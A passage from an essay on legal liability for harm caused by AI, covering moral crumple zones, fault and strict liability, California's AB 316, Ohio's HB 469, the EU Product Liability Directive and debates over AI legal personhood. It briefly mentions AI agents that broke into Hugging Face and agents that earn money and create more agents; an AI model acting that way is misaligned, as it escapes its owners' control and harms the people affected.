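The front of a modern car is designed to crumple in a crash and absorb force that would otherwise reach the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way when an automated system fails. The blame falls on the nearest person, even though that person had only limited control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

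One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but years of flying with an autopilot had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when doing so was especially difficult.

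Vasquez's case is similar in some ways. She was the only person prosecutors charged, although Uber's staff had decided that the car should not brake hard in an emergency and that one operator per car was enough. They had given her the job of watching a machine for hours in case it failed, which people do badly. Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop watching.

But Vasquez had more control than Elish's term suggests. The brake pedal worked, and by the NTSB's account she had time to use it. The pilots of Flight 447, by contrast, were trying to fly the aircraft. Vasquez seems to have deserved some blame, and Uber more than it got. Elish only needs to show that people stop looking for others to blame once they have found the operator, even if the operator is partly at fault.

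This is a problem for the human-control claim even where step 5 is true. Step 5 assigns responsibility to people without specifying which people, and the person closest to the accident is the easiest to find. Trudy Perez, the parking attendant hit by a delivery robot, is suing an unnamed remote operator as well as Starship. If Starship can show that the operator had a camera and a stop button, a jury might focus less on the software. Rules that require a human supervisor can have the same effect if the supervisor has too little time or information to intervene.

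### Paying without being at fault

Civil law can compensate victims without finding a culprit. Suppose a courier firm runs a fleet of delivery robots without rear sensors, and one backs into someone. Fitting and maintaining the sensors would have cost $50,000 a year. Without them, the firm could expect such an accident about once every twenty years, with an injury worth $400,000, or an average of $20,000 a year.

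Under fault liability, the injured person has to prove that the firm was careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that it is careless to leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The sensors cost $50,000 a year and would save only $20,000, so by Hand's test the firm was not careless and owes nothing. If they had cost $10,000, leaving them out would have been careless and the firm would have to pay the $400,000. Courts don't usually do this calculation explicitly, and many people would object to trading injuries against money, but judges do ask what a reasonable firm would have done.

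Under strict liability, the firm pays the $400,000 either way. The injured person only has to prove that the robot caused the injury. Courts have long applied this rule to people who use explosives or keep dangerous wild animals. The usual justifications are that the firm profits from the robots and can insure against accidents more easily than a passer-by. If the firm makes a million deliveries a year, the expected cost is two cents a delivery.

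Product liability applies to whoever made or sold the robot. The injured person must show that the robot was defective, for example because a factory worker left a wire loose, the design was unsafe, or the manual didn't warn that the robot could reverse without checking behind it. For a loose wire, it doesn't matter how careful the manufacturer was. Unsafe designs are harder, because many American courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its dangers against the cost of a safer one. Courts may then compare $50,000 with $20,000 again, even though the liability is officially strict.

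Moffatt had to prove fault. If Air Canada had been strictly liable for its chatbot's errors, Rivers would not have needed to decide whether the airline took reasonable care.

### Laws that settle the answer in advance

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a California case, this would defeat the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada.

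AB 316 doesn't by itself make anyone liable. Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The courier firm in the example could not argue that the robot had decided to reverse by itself, but it could still win a negligence case by showing that it had taken reasonable care. AB 316 also doesn't specify how to divide damages between a company that trains a model and one that uses it, which may be what the parties most want to dispute.

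Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that it would declare AI systems "nonsentient", deny them legal personhood, and prohibit them from marrying, owning property, running a business or bearing liability. Users would be liable instead, and developers, manufacturers and owners would have to prioritize safety in their designs. The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has faced some ridicule over the ban on AI marriage. According to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026), he says the bill is more about stopping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions.

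The bill has not become law. It had committee hearings on 21 October and 4 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. A year later it was still in the committee, which Claggett chairs. He said in November 2026 that none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Lawmakers had until the middle of December to pass it, and a bill that doesn't pass by the end of the two-year session lapses.

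When asked about a rival bill that would fine developers whose models encourage self-harm, Claggett said the developers were not the problem, because it was "a bot acting through its SI systems" (SI means "super intelligence"). His view that developers shouldn't pay is consistent with his own bill, which puts liability mainly on users. But blaming a bot that acts by itself, generations removed from its developers, is very close to the excuse that California has abolished.

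Other states have got further. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have introduced or passed laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The article criticizes these laws for having no expiry date or procedure for scientific review, and for not distinguishing today's systems from later ones. Its claim that they close the question permanently is exaggerated, because a legislature can repeal its own laws, but a vote is still a poor way to find out whether something is conscious.

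Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, wants to stop companies from shifting the blame for a self-driving car's accident onto the car, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). He compared AI to a hammer and said neither should have rights. The aim is reasonable, but Uber's car wasn't a legal person in 2018 and nobody tried to blame it. The blame went to the operator, and a law on AI personhood would have made no difference to her.

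The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and liability under it does not depend on whether the AI has a mind. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. If the technical evidence is so complex that it would be excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court may presume what the injured person has shown to be likely.

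The directive also covers products much like the elevator Andreas Matthias imagined, which changes its own settings after it is sold. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective, and a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour does harm. Neither Matthias's executive, who missed a deal, nor Moffatt could have claimed under the directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss.

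A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, was meant to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts could also have presumed, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had led to the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Anyone in the EU with a claim like Moffatt's therefore depends on the national law of one of its 27 countries.

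### Whether an AI could be the one who pays

All these laws hold a human being or a company liable. The alternative is to make the AI system a legal person that can own money, sign contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" so that they could pay for the damage they caused, but the Commission never proposed it.

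Companies are already legal persons, though nobody thinks a company has experiences in the way its employees do. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal's Forum, points out that American law has never had a single definition of who or what counts as a person. Undark (2026) describes legal personhood as a way to allocate rights and accountability, not a claim about inner nature. If so, a legislature could grant or refuse it to a machine regardless of whether the machine has a mind.

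There is also a practical argument for it. When a dozen companies have contributed to an AI agent, an injured person may not know whom to sue. An agent with its own insured fund would give them one obvious defendant.

But the fund might be nearly empty. Suppose a firm sets up a trading agent as a legal person, gives it $10,000, and keeps the profits. If the agent causes losses of $1 million, its victims get one cent for each dollar and the firm owes nothing more. People already abuse companies in this way, and courts sometimes make the owners pay, but copying an agent a thousand times is much easier than running a thousand companies. The essay in Undark calls the general danger "responsibility laundering". Legislators could require every agent to carry enough insurance, but they can do that without making agents legal persons, as Arizona already does for delivery robots.

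In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call personhood for AI both unjustified and disastrous. They think present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given how engineers build them. They add that any consciousness in these systems would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because AI systems increasingly work in swarms. Swarms would also make it difficult to put an AI on trial. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on the same model, and it isn't clear whether they would count as hundreds of persons, one, or something in between. But the point about consciousness counts only against giving AI systems the rights that people have, not against treating them like companies, which Hoel and Aguirre oppose separately.

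Some people think that refusing AI legal personhood would be unjust. *Tool or Colleague?*, which argues against personhood for AI, quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who felt that rejecting it was "akin to" slave owners denying rights to slaves. Solum eventually rejected the comparison. If machines could suffer, they might well deserve protection, but the law could protect them without making them liable, as cruelty laws already do for horses.

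### Who gains from talk of conscious machines

In *Debates over AI consciousness are a trap* (MIT Technology Review, August 2026), Rumman Chowdhury argues that words such as "rogue" and "autonomous" help AI companies escape liability. She named this habit "moral outsourcing" in 2018. In many lawsuits against these companies, lawyers argue that the AI is a faulty product. If the AI became a legal person, she writes, victims might no longer be able to argue that a company sold them something defective. The company could then compare the AI to an employee who acted outside the scope of the job, and employers often don't have to pay for harm caused that way.

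Chowdhury's example is the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after a long attachment to a chatbot. His mother sued its maker, Character Technologies, over a lack of safeguards for minors. Chowdhury fears that if the chatbot were a legal person, the company could say the chatbot had broken the rules by itself.

Fernando (2026) makes a similar accusation in *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, warning that a claim of consciousness could become "the ultimate shield against scrutiny, liability, and competition". The investor Roger McNamee makes the same complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic in the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026). But companies can also gain by denying that machines are conscious. The same column describes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, criticising Anthropic for taking the possibility seriously, and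 notes that Anthropic is both a competitor of Microsoft and a supplier he wants to stop paying. Commercial motives are not evidence of whether a machine has experiences. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, doubt that tests could settle the question either, because their results always need interpreting. They argue that the debate is really a proxy for one about legal protection.

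Chowdhury is right about the danger of legal personhood, but consciousness alone wouldn't shift liability. Human employees are conscious, and their employers still pay for most of the harm they do at work. Dogs are presumably conscious too, and many American states make the owner pay for a bite even if the dog has never bitten anyone. A company that persuaded a court that its chatbot had feelings would still need a separate rule releasing it from liability.

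She also supports her case with a form of the human-control claim, that the people who build AI directly or indirectly drive whatever it does, and that harms occur because companies were negligent. This is often true, and the lawsuits may prove it in particular cases, but it is too strong as a general claim because a careful company can also build something that does harm. Her opposition to personhood doesn't depend on it, and victims are better off with a rule that doesn't require them to prove negligence.

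Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, three researchers at Harvard. They would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone is responsible for them, much as medieval English law distinguished dogs from foxes and wolves. New York City's business chatbot, which told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, would be a Pomeranian. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, but the city would still have to correct it and compensate anyone it harmed. A system that controls a car would be a pit bull, with stricter rules for its owner. Foxes are low-risk systems without a clear owner, such as a free model that thousands of people have copied and changed.

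Wolves are dangerous systems that nobody is accountable for, such as agents that earn their own money and make more agents. Farrar treats the Hugging Face break-in as a version of this, but those agents belonged to OpenAI, so they were closer to pit bulls that had escaped from their owner's yard. With a real wolf, there might be nobody to sue, but governments could still compensate the victims from a fund that all AI developers had to pay into, as some already do for the victims of uninsured drivers.

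If a machine has an owner or a maker, a legislature can make that person or company pay for harm the machine causes without deciding whether it has a mind. Under strict liability, the legislature can also leave open whether anyone was to blame. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay a bite victim's doctor's bill even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and the owner did nothing wrong.
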